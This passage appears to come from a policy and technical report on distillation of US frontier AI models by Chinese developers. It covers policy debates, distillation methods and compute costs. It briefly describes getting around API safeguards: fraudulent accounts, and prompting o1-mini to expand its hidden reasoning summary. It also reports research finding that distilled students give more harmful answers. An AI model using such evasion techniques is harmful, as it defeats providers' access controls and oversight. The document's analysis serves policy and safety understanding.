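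The timing of the narrowing is more informative. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a Washington think tank that wants stronger action against distillation, charts the two countries' best scores on Epoch AI's general index. The American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. It was 5 points when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. The security agencies date the distillation campaigns to "at least late 2024", by which time most of the narrowing had happened. Chinese developers may have trained on ChatGPT's answers earlier without anyone noticing. But a roughly constant compute gap cannot explain the narrowing either. DeepSeek's speed in taking up reasoning models probably explains part of it, which supports the view that know-how matters.

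Kimi K3 is hard to reconcile with the view that compute alone decides who keeps up. In April, Ho thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Three months later, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that K3 had cut the lag from 6–9 months to 3–5, with "far, far fewer resources" than OpenAI or Anthropic had. Lambert attributed at most a relatively small part of this to distillation. He pointed to Moonshot's redesigned architecture and training recipe, which the company said made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into ability, and added that catching up costs less than inventing the next method. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* presents K3 as less impressive. It says that Claude's outputs clearly helped but were far from the full explanation, and that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch index fell exactly on the existing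 Chinese trend line.

Moonshot may also have had more chips than outsiders assumed. Lambert and Brand believe that Chinese companies gained a lot of compute in the six to nine months before July 2026, partly by using restricted chips in countries such as Malaysia. These companies also have fewer customers, so they can use more of their compute for training. The compute explanation could then still hold, but it would be hard to disprove, because its supporters can attribute any surprisingly good Chinese model to chips that nobody has counted.

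### What happened when access tightened

Late in 2026, Chinese companies found it harder to distill models and to get foreign compute, which gives some idea of how much each matters. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. The company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said new American limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas compute would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

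The safeguards slowed Moonshot too. Constantin reports that it began distilling Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy.

These accounts contradict Millidge's prediction that losing access would do little harm, at least in the short run. They also suggest that losing compute would hurt more, though the comparison is uneven because the safeguards only made distillation harder, while Moonshot's estimate is for a total loss of foreign chips. The estimates come from a few anonymous people, and a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame the US government. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

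### Where holders of this view part on policy

If compute decides who keeps up, chip controls look like the stronger policy. Chan attributes Chinese companies' shortage of compute to both export controls and limited capital. Lambert wrote in February that restricting chip sales would be "far more impactful" than trying to stop distillation, which he thought almost impossible. Ho is less certain how long the advantage will last, because China may smuggle or rent more chips and will eventually make better ones. But the leaders can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

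Lambert also thinks alarm about distillation could do harm. He supports stopping companies from using false identities or tricking models into revealing hidden reasoning. But he fears that a broad campaign against distillation would lead to restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which American academics and small companies depend on, while Chinese companies kept distilling anyway. Toner is more willing to act against the practice and recommends measures, such as sharing intelligence about misuse, that also work against other threats. A policy aimed only at distillation might take staff away from detecting Chinese use of American models for cyberattacks.

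The investor Kevin Xu would deliberately leave some of the access in place. Interconnects relays his argument that distillation is a "crutch" and that Chinese companies that rely on it will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. He argues that cutting them off would give the United States a short-term advantage but risk creating stronger competitors later. This assumes that the companies are not already learning those techniques. Lambert, who has visited several of them, thinks their reinforcement learning systems are excellent. If he is right, there is little dependence on distillation left to preserve.

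## The view that copying is the normal way to catch up

Kevin Xu would tolerate some distillation because he thinks it keeps Chinese companies behind. Others would tolerate it because they regard copying as an ordinary part of development, which today's leaders went through themselves. They often treat three separate claims as one: that copying is legitimate, that nobody can stop it, and that it is good for the world. A government could accept any one of these and reject the other two. It might think distillation is wrong but see no way to prevent it, or consider it lawful and still want to slow it down.

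### The economic case for tolerating copies

In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, the Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang (2002) argues that most rich countries protected their industries and had weak patent laws while they were catching up. Rich countries now often advise poorer ones to adopt free trade and strong patent laws, on the grounds that these policies made them rich. Henry VII taxed England's exports of raw wool and poached skilled workers from the Low Countries to build up English cloth-making. The United States, whose cotton mills owed their start partly to Samuel Slater's knowledge of British machinery, had the most heavily protected economy in the world between the Civil War and the Second World War. Switzerland had no full patent law until 1907 and the Netherlands had none from 1869 to 1912, so both could use foreign inventions freely.

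Chang takes his title from Friedrich List, a 19th-century German economist. List said that Britain, in preaching free trade to Germany and America, was like someone who climbs to the top and then kicks away the ladder. Chang thinks rich countries now do the same with patents, and wants World Trade Organization rules to let poorer countries have looser patent laws.

This history supports the charge of hypocrisy better than it supports copying as a way to grow. Most of Chang's examples involve tariffs and subsidies. By his own account, the Dutch and the Swiss had already reached the technological frontier by the 18th century, so they are odd examples of catching up. He also points out that annual growth per person in developing countries fell from 3% in 1960–80 to 1.5% over the next two decades, as rich countries pressed their policies on them. But the WTO's patent agreement only took effect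 in 1995, so patents can't explain much of that slowdown.

Chang is concerned with fairness to followers. The usual worry about leaders is that nobody will pay to invent something that others can copy at once. Boldrin and Levine (2005), in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, test this worry against an extreme case. An innovator spends a fixed cost C and gets a single copy of something new, such as a recording. Anyone who buys it can reproduce it as well as the innovator can, and the number of copies multiplies by β in every period. Competition then drives the price down. But the first copy is scarce, and a buyer will pay for everything that it and its descendants will later earn. The innovator can therefore sell it for

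q₀ = Σ (βδ)ᵗ u′(βᵗ), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where u′(βᵗ) is the price of using one copy for one period when βᵗ copies exist, and δ (less than one) discounts later income. The innovation pays if q₀ is at least C.

Faster copying can raise or lower this sum, depending on how demand responds to price. If the number of copies quadruples and the price halves, total revenue doubles, but if the price falls to a sixteenth, revenue drops to a quarter. Copying hurts the innovator most where buyers have little use for extra copies, and even there the innovator earns something before the copies spread.

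A company that distils a closed model avoids the payment on which this result depends. It pays the ordinary price per token, often through a false account, so the leader can't charge it extra for the right to copy. The leader's reward has to come mainly from being first. Boldrin and Levine (2013), in *The Case Against Patents*, argue that being first usually pays well enough. They reviewed 24 studies and found weak or no evidence that stronger patents increase innovation. In a survey they cite, more than half of research managers called lead time important for earning a return on an innovation. Outside drugs and medical instruments, fewer than 35% considered patents important. Apple sold over 5 million iPhones in the 16 months before its first serious competitor appeared, though it isn't a clean example because Apple also held patents. Those 16 months are also much longer than the roughly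 three months that now separate the best open-weight model from the best closed ones.

Boldrin and Levine accept that a patent could be worthwhile if an innovation costs a great deal to make, costs very little to imitate, and faces demand that barely responds to price. Frontier models cost a great deal to make, but CNAS and Lambert disagree about whether they are cheap to imitate. If Lambert is right, imitation is expensive and leaders need less protection. The case for protecting leaders' profits from distillation therefore depends on followers getting a large share of their capabilities from it.

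### Legitimacy and the double standard

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the American security agencies on 9 September 2026, the day after their advisory. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it called distillation a "neutral technical method" that developers everywhere use and that helps to bridge development gaps. It accused the United States of a double standard, saying that American companies' own research reports disclose that they distil Chinese models extensively. It also complained that some American user agreements exclude whole regions, which it called an abuse of market power. It offered talks but threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

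The ministry also denies the facts, at least for "industrial-scale" distillation. In July, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, it had argued that Chinese models come out too soon after the American ones for the accusation to make sense. As in the dispute over Kimi K3, this argument does not rule out distillation from older American models. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that Toner directs, noted that in July the ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. The two positions are compatible, but Chinese companies need the second as a defence only if they do distil American models.

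Chinese academics have given examples to support the charge of a double standard. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a commentary on the White House memorandum, points to Alpaca and Vicuna, which researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained on data from OpenAI's GPT models. It also cites Composer 2, a model that the American coding company Cursor launched in March 2026. After developers found the name of a Kimi model in its responses, a Cursor co-founder admitted that the company had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

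Cursor's case differs from the Chinese campaigns because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to build on, whereas the Chinese companies needed fraudulent accounts to reach Claude. Elon Musk's xAI is a better example, since it "partly" distilled a rival's closed models and the White House memorandum is about foreign companies. Lambert adds in Interconnects that American developers had hardly enforced their terms before the recent Chinese cases. He knows of only one earlier prominent case in which a provider restricted a company's accounts.

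The American companies find it harder to answer questions about how they trained the teacher models. DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that companies that crawled the web to build their models, and call this fair use, are in a weak position to object when others query those models. Thompson, quoted in Gruber (2026), describes language models as themselves a distillation of the open internet's knowledge. A group of authors sued Anthropic for allegedly downloading about 7 million pirated books. According to Fudan University, a Californian court ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use but allowed the claims over pirated copies to proceed, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. When Anthropic made its own accusations five months later, Musk asked how the Chinese companies dared to steal what Anthropic had stolen from human coders.

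If Anthropic wronged the authors, that still doesn't give Moonshot the right to use false accounts. The authors also had a court that could make Anthropic pay, while Anthropic has no such court for its complaint against Moonshot. The charge of hypocrisy is a better argument against making a model's answers its developer's legal property, because a company that had learned from everyone else's text without asking could then forbid others to learn from its own.

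In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) opposes such a right for this reason. The commentary, first published in Lawfare, also rejects the word "theft", because a distiller never gets the weights or code, only the kind of answer any customer could get. Sokhansanj would instead target false identities and other ways of evading access limits. Xu and Lambert take much the same position. In his newsletter, Interconnected, Xu compares Anthropic to a restaurant that can refuse to serve anyone. Lambert wants people to call the offence jailbreaking or abuse, so that "distillation" doesn't come to mean a crime.

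Lambert's concern about the word "distillation" comes from how researchers work. A developer might use a GPT model to write a first batch of examples and train a small tool on them, such as one that turns PDFs into clean text. The tool then produces a huge amount of text, and the developer trains a new model on that text from scratch. Lambert asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT. A broad rule against distillation would need to specify whether such models count, because small developers couldn't risk guessing wrong.

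### Whether anyone can stop it

Thompson thinks that stopping distillation is "nearly impossible", because distilling a model amounts to querying its API. In Stratechery he proposes that the United States legalise it, at least at home. Congress would declare that collecting training data is fair use, which would protect the leading AI developers from lawsuits, and in return it would bar them from forbidding distillation in their terms of service. Thompson argues that because American open-weight developers obey those terms, they build worse models than their Chinese rivals and end up distilling American models indirectly, through Chinese ones. Lambert, who also doubts that a ban would work, points to Chinese multimedia models, whose developers take risks with copyrighted material that no American company would.

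Xu, by contrast, thinks cutting off access would work but wouldn't matter for long. In his view, companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they are short of good data, whereas AI teams inside Xiaomi or ByteDance can use data from the rest of the business. One Chinese team told him it had tried local data suppliers and found their data too poor to be worth the money. But supplying data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter and far easier to build up than the production of advanced chipmaking machines. Xu therefore expects Chinese suppliers to meet the demand, and calls the loss of distillation "a temporary setback for some labs". Fudan University similarly predicts higher costs late in training and a shortage of synthetic data, followed by faster innovation.

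Xu's division between the two groups of companies now looks doubtful. When he wrote, Anthropic had not publicly accused any of the big technology companies. It has since accused Alibaba, which has plenty of its own data, of the largest campaign. Alibaba may have wanted examples of difficult coding and agentic work that its other businesses don't produce.

A temporary setback may also be enough for supporters of restrictions. Few of them expect to stop every query, and a delay is valuable to them if the leaders use the time well. When the whole lag is three to seven months, even a two-month delay in releasing a model makes a noticeable difference. Z.ai's missed date for GLM-5.5 suggests that better safeguards can cause delays of about this size. Xu thinks the companies could emerge stronger, but he doesn't estimate how long that would take, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on that.

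### Whether the world gains from wider access

The case for letting AI capabilities spread widely is partly about price and choice. Fudan University reports that DeepSeek offered V4-Pro in April 2026 for $3.48 per million tokens of output, well below comparable American models, and that developers have made more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in China's state-run Global Times, cite figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. Four of the five most used models there in the first week of September were Chinese. OpenRouter counts only its own traffic, so this doesn't show that Chinese models lead overall. But many American companies want them, and China's Ministry of Commerce pointed in July to nearly 200 US start-ups that had asked Washington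 not to cut off access.

Sokhansanj is more concerned about the power of a few companies, which have most of the computing capacity and the largest stores of user data. Distillation gives others a way to compete with them. Their advantage would grow if the law stopped others from learning from them but still let them learn from everyone. Lambert doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright, but he thinks that legal risk and paperwork could drive out small contributors, and that replacing the Chinese models would take at least six months. He returned to the subject in July in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026).

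These benefits come from low prices and open weights, and it's unclear how much distillation contributed to them. Chinese accounts of this are inconsistent. The Commerce Ministry says that distillation helps developing countries, while Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported. Fudan's commentary likewise credits Chinese engineers' own designs and argues that Americans overestimate distillation. If that is right, the world would lose little if distillation stopped. China has also faced the accusation that Chang made against the West. At the Foreign Ministry's press conference on 9 September, a reporter asked Mao about comments that China was "pulling up the ladder" on poorer countries, which she denied.

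The most serious objection to wide diffusion is that some AI capabilities are dangerous. A country that copied a loom got cheaper cloth. Dye-making was somewhat closer to a dangerous capability, since German dye companies went on to make poison gas in the First World War, but anyone who wanted to follow them needed factories and trained chemists. Someone with a copied model that is good at finding flaws in software needs only enough chips to run it. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including Artzi's own, but still takes this concern seriously. Artzi compares the imperfect safeguards on closed models to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. A closed model also has an owner whom victims can hold liable.

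Sokhansanj replies that restricting distillation for safety makes sense only if distillation adds to the danger, and nobody knows how much it does. DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among China's most powerful. Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to investigate whether distillation improves dangerous skills, whether it removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help. Evidence of a real risk could then justify stronger measures.

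This is a reasonable way to decide about most products, because a government can withdraw them if they turn out to be harmful, but it is harder to defend for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Some supporters of open models have begun to reconsider the risk. On 30 October 2026, after a run of critical software vulnerabilities led people to call the month "Black October", Lambert (2026) published an article titled "Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?"

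## What a model gains from training on another model's outputs

All three views depend on how much a student model gains from its teacher's answers. Outsiders can't see the Chinese companies' gains, but researchers have trained many smaller models on other models' outputs and published the results. Their experiments give a fair idea of which skills carry over and how much the student must have learned beforehand.

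### The 2015 method

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress what a large network had learned into a small one that would be cheap to run. They worked with networks that sort inputs into classes, such as pictures of different objects. A network of this kind computes a raw score (a logit) for every class and converts the logits into probabilities:

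qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and T is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. Suppose the large network's logits for a photo of a BMW are 6 for "BMW", 3 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 3, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The order stays the same, but the higher temperature makes it much easier for the student to learn that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, which it couldn't learn from the correct label alone.

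During training, both networks use the same raised temperature. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

D is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and positive otherwise. Hinton and colleagues instead minimised the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, which differs from D only by an amount that depends on the teacher, so minimising either gives the same best student. They got better results by adding a second, lower-weighted term that rewards the student for predicting the correct label. Raising the temperature weakens the first term's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about T², so they multiplied that term by T² to keep the balance. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

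On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when it learned from the labels alone, and 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected a general bias against that class, the network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network had given "3" a small probability whenever another digit looked a bit like a 3.

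### Training on text alone

A language model makes this calculation for every token it writes, assigning a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Commercial APIs usually hide these probabilities, as *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points out. A follower therefore uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to make the student more likely to produce the teacher's chosen tokens. This training minimises −Σₜ log q(yₜ), where yₜ is the teacher's token at position t and q(yₜ) is the probability the student assigns to it.

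The teacher's text still carries some information about its hidden probabilities. If the teacher would write "so" 60% of the time and "therefore" 40%, a large sample of its answers will contain the two words in about that ratio, and the student will move towards the same ratio. A follower can recover part of what the API hides by collecting more answers. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build training data for reasoning models. It found that asking the teacher each question many times could enlarge a dataset at least 16-fold, and often worked as well as finding new questions.

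A student model learns far more from reasoning traces than from final answers. The answer to a hard maths problem may be a single number, which gives the student almost nothing to imitate, while the trace may run to thousands of tokens and include wrong turns, checks and corrections. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 examples with traces averaging 11,600 tokens and removed the passages in which the teacher went back over its own work, leaving about 300 tokens per trace. A student trained on the shortened traces averaged 26.3 across four tests of maths, science and coding, compared with 51.4 for one trained on the full traces.

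Stripping the traces removed both the reflection and most of the length, so either could explain the fall. In another version, the researchers kept whole traces but dropped every example longer than 2,048 tokens, and the student scored 34.2. Reflection therefore isn't enough without length, although this version also had fewer, and probably easier, examples. The researchers also searched a large collection of web text for similar traces and found no close matches.

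Lambert thinks that a closed model's answers would be very hard to train on without the reasoning, and that followers get the reasoning by working around the API's intended behaviour. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini showed users only a summary of its reasoning. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University prompted it in 2024 to expand the summary into a full trace.

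### How close students come to their teachers

The first wave of imitation mostly copied style. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the students did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised manner, which hid their factual errors from raters who didn't know the subject. Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. A student trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions about Wikipedia topics came close to ChatGPT on questions of that type. The researchers concluded that developers of open models would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

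By January 2025 developers had both better base models and reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek generated 800,000 examples with R1 and fine-tuned several open-weight models on them without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems that R1 and four of the fine-tuned models, all Qwen models, solved at the first attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
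|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The largest student came within ten points of R1 on every test. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH-500 but got only 33.8% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%. A small model can probably solve many MATH-500 problems by imitating a method, but GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. A small model can store less of that knowledge, and a few billion tokens of worked examples won't supply it. Epoch AI found a similar difference when it compared the students with ordinary pretrained models. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach the same score by several times on GPQA, but by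 orders of magnitude on MATH.

DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with no examples from R1, the model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA. The distilled version scored 72.6% and 62.1%. At least for small models, which may rarely find good solutions by themselves, this is evidence against Millidge's argument that the big jumps come from reinforcement learning.

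But the result may reflect DeepSeek's recipe as much as the two methods. In March 2025 Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, and credited reinforcement learning for its abilities. Guha and colleagues measured it at 78.3% on AIME and 65.0% on GPQA, slightly ahead of the distilled model, though the test set-ups differed. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is an economical way to improve small models, but that advancing the frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

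Such results can sound stronger than they are. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B on tens of thousands of distilled solutions and announced that it had surpassed OpenAI's o1-preview. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems and o1-preview solved 12, a difference too small to mean much. It also solved far fewer than its teacher, o1-mini, which solved 21.

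A student can surpass its teacher on narrow tasks, although Huang and colleagues also warn that it never really can. Guha and colleagues asked R1 to classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, which it did with 73.9% accuracy. They then gave R1 each of 2,000 opinions five times, kept the answers that agreed with the majority, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The student reached 81.9%, up from 27.1% before training, without any labels from human experts. The majority vote had removed many of R1's occasional mistakes, so the training data was more accurate than R1 itself. A follower could use the same method wherever answers are short enough to compare, but that excludes most of the long coding work that the 2026 campaigns targeted.

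### Why the strongest teacher is often not the best

Guha and colleagues compared teachers by having different models answer the same kinds of questions and training the same 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 examples from each. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 was the stronger model overall and scored 8 to 23 points higher on several tests. The student averaged 44.2 when trained on QwQ-32B's maths examples, compared with 41.6 for R1's. With coding examples, the averages were 44.2 and 42.3.

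When the researchers replaced R1's answers with Claude 3.7's in a set of about 1,000 maths and science problems, the student model's score on MATH-500 fell from 95.4% to 87.0%. Using Claude as the teacher for coding or science also gave slightly worse results on most tests. MiniMax may therefore not have got better training data when it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day.

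The experiments don't show why a weaker model teaches better. QwQ-32B and the student both come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the student may have found QwQ's style easier to imitate. Trivial formatting habits in a teacher's outputs can also affect the student's score. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus often left out the marks that show where code begins, so the test software could not find the programs. The student trained on Phi's coding examples scored 0.5 on coding, while R1's student scored 27.2.

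The choice of questions mattered more than the choice between QwQ and R1. With R1 as the teacher throughout, average scores ranged from 21.6 to 38.8 depending on the source of coding questions. The final recipe used 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B to train OpenThinker3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by 12.4 points on average.

Finding such a recipe takes much more compute than applying it. Each trial dataset was 2.6% the size of the final one. If training compute grows in proportion to the number of examples, 1,000 trial runs would take about 26 times as much compute as the final run. A follower with millions of Claude's answers still has to run trials like these to find out which answers help.

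### When the teacher scores the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on a teacher's text gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. In a long task, one unusual step can put it in a situation that none of its training examples cover and lead to further errors.

On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student do the writing. The student attempts a task, and the teacher then processes the attempt and computes how probable it would have made each token. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, most of them at the Chinese company Xiaomi, turn this into a score for every token:

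Aₜ = log p(yₜ) − log q(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token the student wrote at position t, p is the teacher's probability for it and q is the student's. If the student gave the token a 10% chance and the teacher gives it 50%, the score is about +1.6, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the score is about −3.9, and training makes it less likely. Training on these scores, averaged over the student's own writing, minimises D(q‖p), the 2015 divergence with the student and teacher swapped. Reinforcement learning often gives an entire attempt a single score, so scoring every token makes learning much faster.

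Ma and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with training on text. They started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and used reinforcement learning to turn copies of it into three specialists, in maths, instruction following and software engineering. They then used each method to transfer the specialists' skills back into the starting model. Training on the specialists' text recovered about 81% of the gain in maths and all of it in instruction following, but only 65% in software engineering. On-policy distillation recovered between 91% and 95% in all three.

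Software engineering is the closest of the three skills to what the followers wanted from Claude. In the test, SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix real faults in existing programs over many steps. The starting model solved 35.8% of the problems and the specialist 51.2%. The student reached 45.8% from text and 50.4% with on-policy scoring. Text therefore transferred a good part of an agentic skill, but conditions were favourable because the teacher was an offshoot of the student. A follower copying an unrelated model would probably recover less.

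An outsider can't do on-policy distillation through an ordinary API account, because it requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. The outsider would need the teacher's weights or an unusually open API. Even developers who own their teachers find the method demanding. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into one model of 250 billion parameters, and calls the teachers' full probabilities "trivial to write down and expensive to serve". A customer can ask Claude to grade a student's attempt in words, the arrangement Thompson and Lambert disagree about, but this gives far less guidance than a score for every token.

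Better access might not help much anyway if the teacher is too different from the student. Ma and colleagues replaced their maths-specialist teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger model that was much better at maths, but the student ended up no better at maths than when it started. With a variant of the method that uses the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each position, the student's AIME scores fell below 1%. The new teacher gave the student's own choices such low probabilities that training mostly penalised them. Large teachers can work, though, because Alibaba has trained small Qwen3 models on-policy from big ones. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that this took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

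In 2026, developers mostly use on-policy distillation with their own models as teachers. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained a separate expert for each field and then distilled all of them into one model. GLM-5's developers used an earlier version of the model to restore skills that later training had weakened. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Kimi K3 among the models whose developers merged several teachers this way. So the distillation mentioned in a Chinese technical report may well involve no American model. Developers could still use Claude's answers earlier, when they fine-tune each expert.

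### Skills outside the training data

Students improve to some extent at things their examples didn't cover, as we would expect if distillation passed on general ability. OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, a test its developers didn't use when choosing their training recipe, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Guha and colleagues also saw science scores rise after training on only maths.

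Such side benefits may not add to the gains from other data, though. Students trained on two of the researchers' coding datasets scored 47.3% and 36.7% on GPQA, a science benchmark. When the researchers added the same science examples to each dataset, both students scored 52.7%. A developer that already has good science data would therefore have gained nothing in science from using the higher-scoring coding set.

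For their second experiment, on breadth, Huang and colleagues picked about 5,000 of their distilled maths solutions that contained self-reflection and translated them into Chinese with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 examples in the two languages and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general assistant. In the November 2026 report carried by AsiaOne, Reuters cited this dataset as an early case of American models' outputs becoming reusable training material.

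The maths examples improved the assistant's answers on other subjects. Three experts rated its replies to 100 questions, mostly about planning, and their average rating rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one half and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other. It also became slightly better at spotting false assumptions in a question. But its accuracy fell on all three tests of factual knowledge, on one from 69.1% to 62.7%. It sometimes claimed to have used a search engine and invented the results. As in 2023, the student model picked up the teacher model's way of working more readily than its knowledge, but this time the way of working was useful.

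Distilled skills can also be brittle. Guha and colleagues gave several reasoning models six versions of a simple word problem that differ in details but need the same reasoning. OpenThinker-32B solved two versions nearly every time and another almost never. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much more consistent. Models that had also gone through reinforcement learning, including QwQ-32B, were just as inconsistent as the purely distilled ones, so distillation may not be the cause. A weaker base model could also explain the inconsistency.

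### Whether safeguards pass to the student

Sokhansanj asks whether distillation removes safeguards, and the published experiments suggest that it tends to weaken those the student already has, even when nobody intends this. Guha and colleagues gave their models 400 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime, and counted the answers that received the worst possible rating. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave such answers 14.5% of the time, while their three successive distilled versions did so 36.8%, 42.8% and 55.5% of the time. The training examples were almost all maths, coding and science. Part of the increase may reflect ability, since a model that reasons better can also answer a harmful question more completely.

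R1, the teacher for the first version, itself gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions in DeepSeek's own tests, compared with 10.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When DeepSeek's filter screened its conversations, R1's rate fell to 8.5%. The filter is separate software that runs alongside the model, so a student trained on R1's maths solutions doesn't acquire it.

A more cautious teacher doesn't solve the problem. On DeepSeek's test, o1 refused about half of the questions. But Huang and colleagues collected only maths solutions from the o1 family, so their student had no refusals to copy. Its average safety score fell from 94.3% to 93.0%, and its score on one of the three tests fell from 92.0% to 86.5%. The smaller loss may be due to a much smaller dataset and a larger student. Guha and colleagues link their result to earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards,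 so the cause is probably fine-tuning in general.

Some developers add safety training of their own. Solar Open 2's twelve specialists include one for safety, and DeepSeek used 106,000 labelled examples to train a separate model that scored R1's answers for safety during reinforcement learning.

### What the student must already have

Distillation looks extremely cheap if one counts only the last step. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Epoch AI put the data needed to distil R1 at about 4 billion tokens, so fine-tuning a student with 32 billion parameters takes about

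6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

That is about one five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1. Going over the data three times would still take less than a thousandth. Generating the examples adds only about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, since a model needs about two operations per active parameter to produce a token, and R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time to produce the 4 billion tokens.

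But the student in DeepSeek's experiment was already a capable model. By Alibaba's account, it pretrained the Qwen2.5 family on about 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that comes to

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about 4,500 times as much as the fine-tuning. With both stages included, the student took nearly nine-tenths as much computing power as its teacher and still scored lower on every test in the table.

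DeepSeek didn't have to pay for that pretraining, because Alibaba had published the weights. Distillation is cheap only for a developer that already has a strong base model, whether it pretrained the model itself or downloaded someone else's.

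## Copied and openly released weights

A follower that obtains the leader's weights gets the same model, with all its knowledge as well as its skills, without having to train a student model. Making another copy takes only storage and the time to send a few terabytes. The owner can't recall the copies and may never learn how their holders have changed them.

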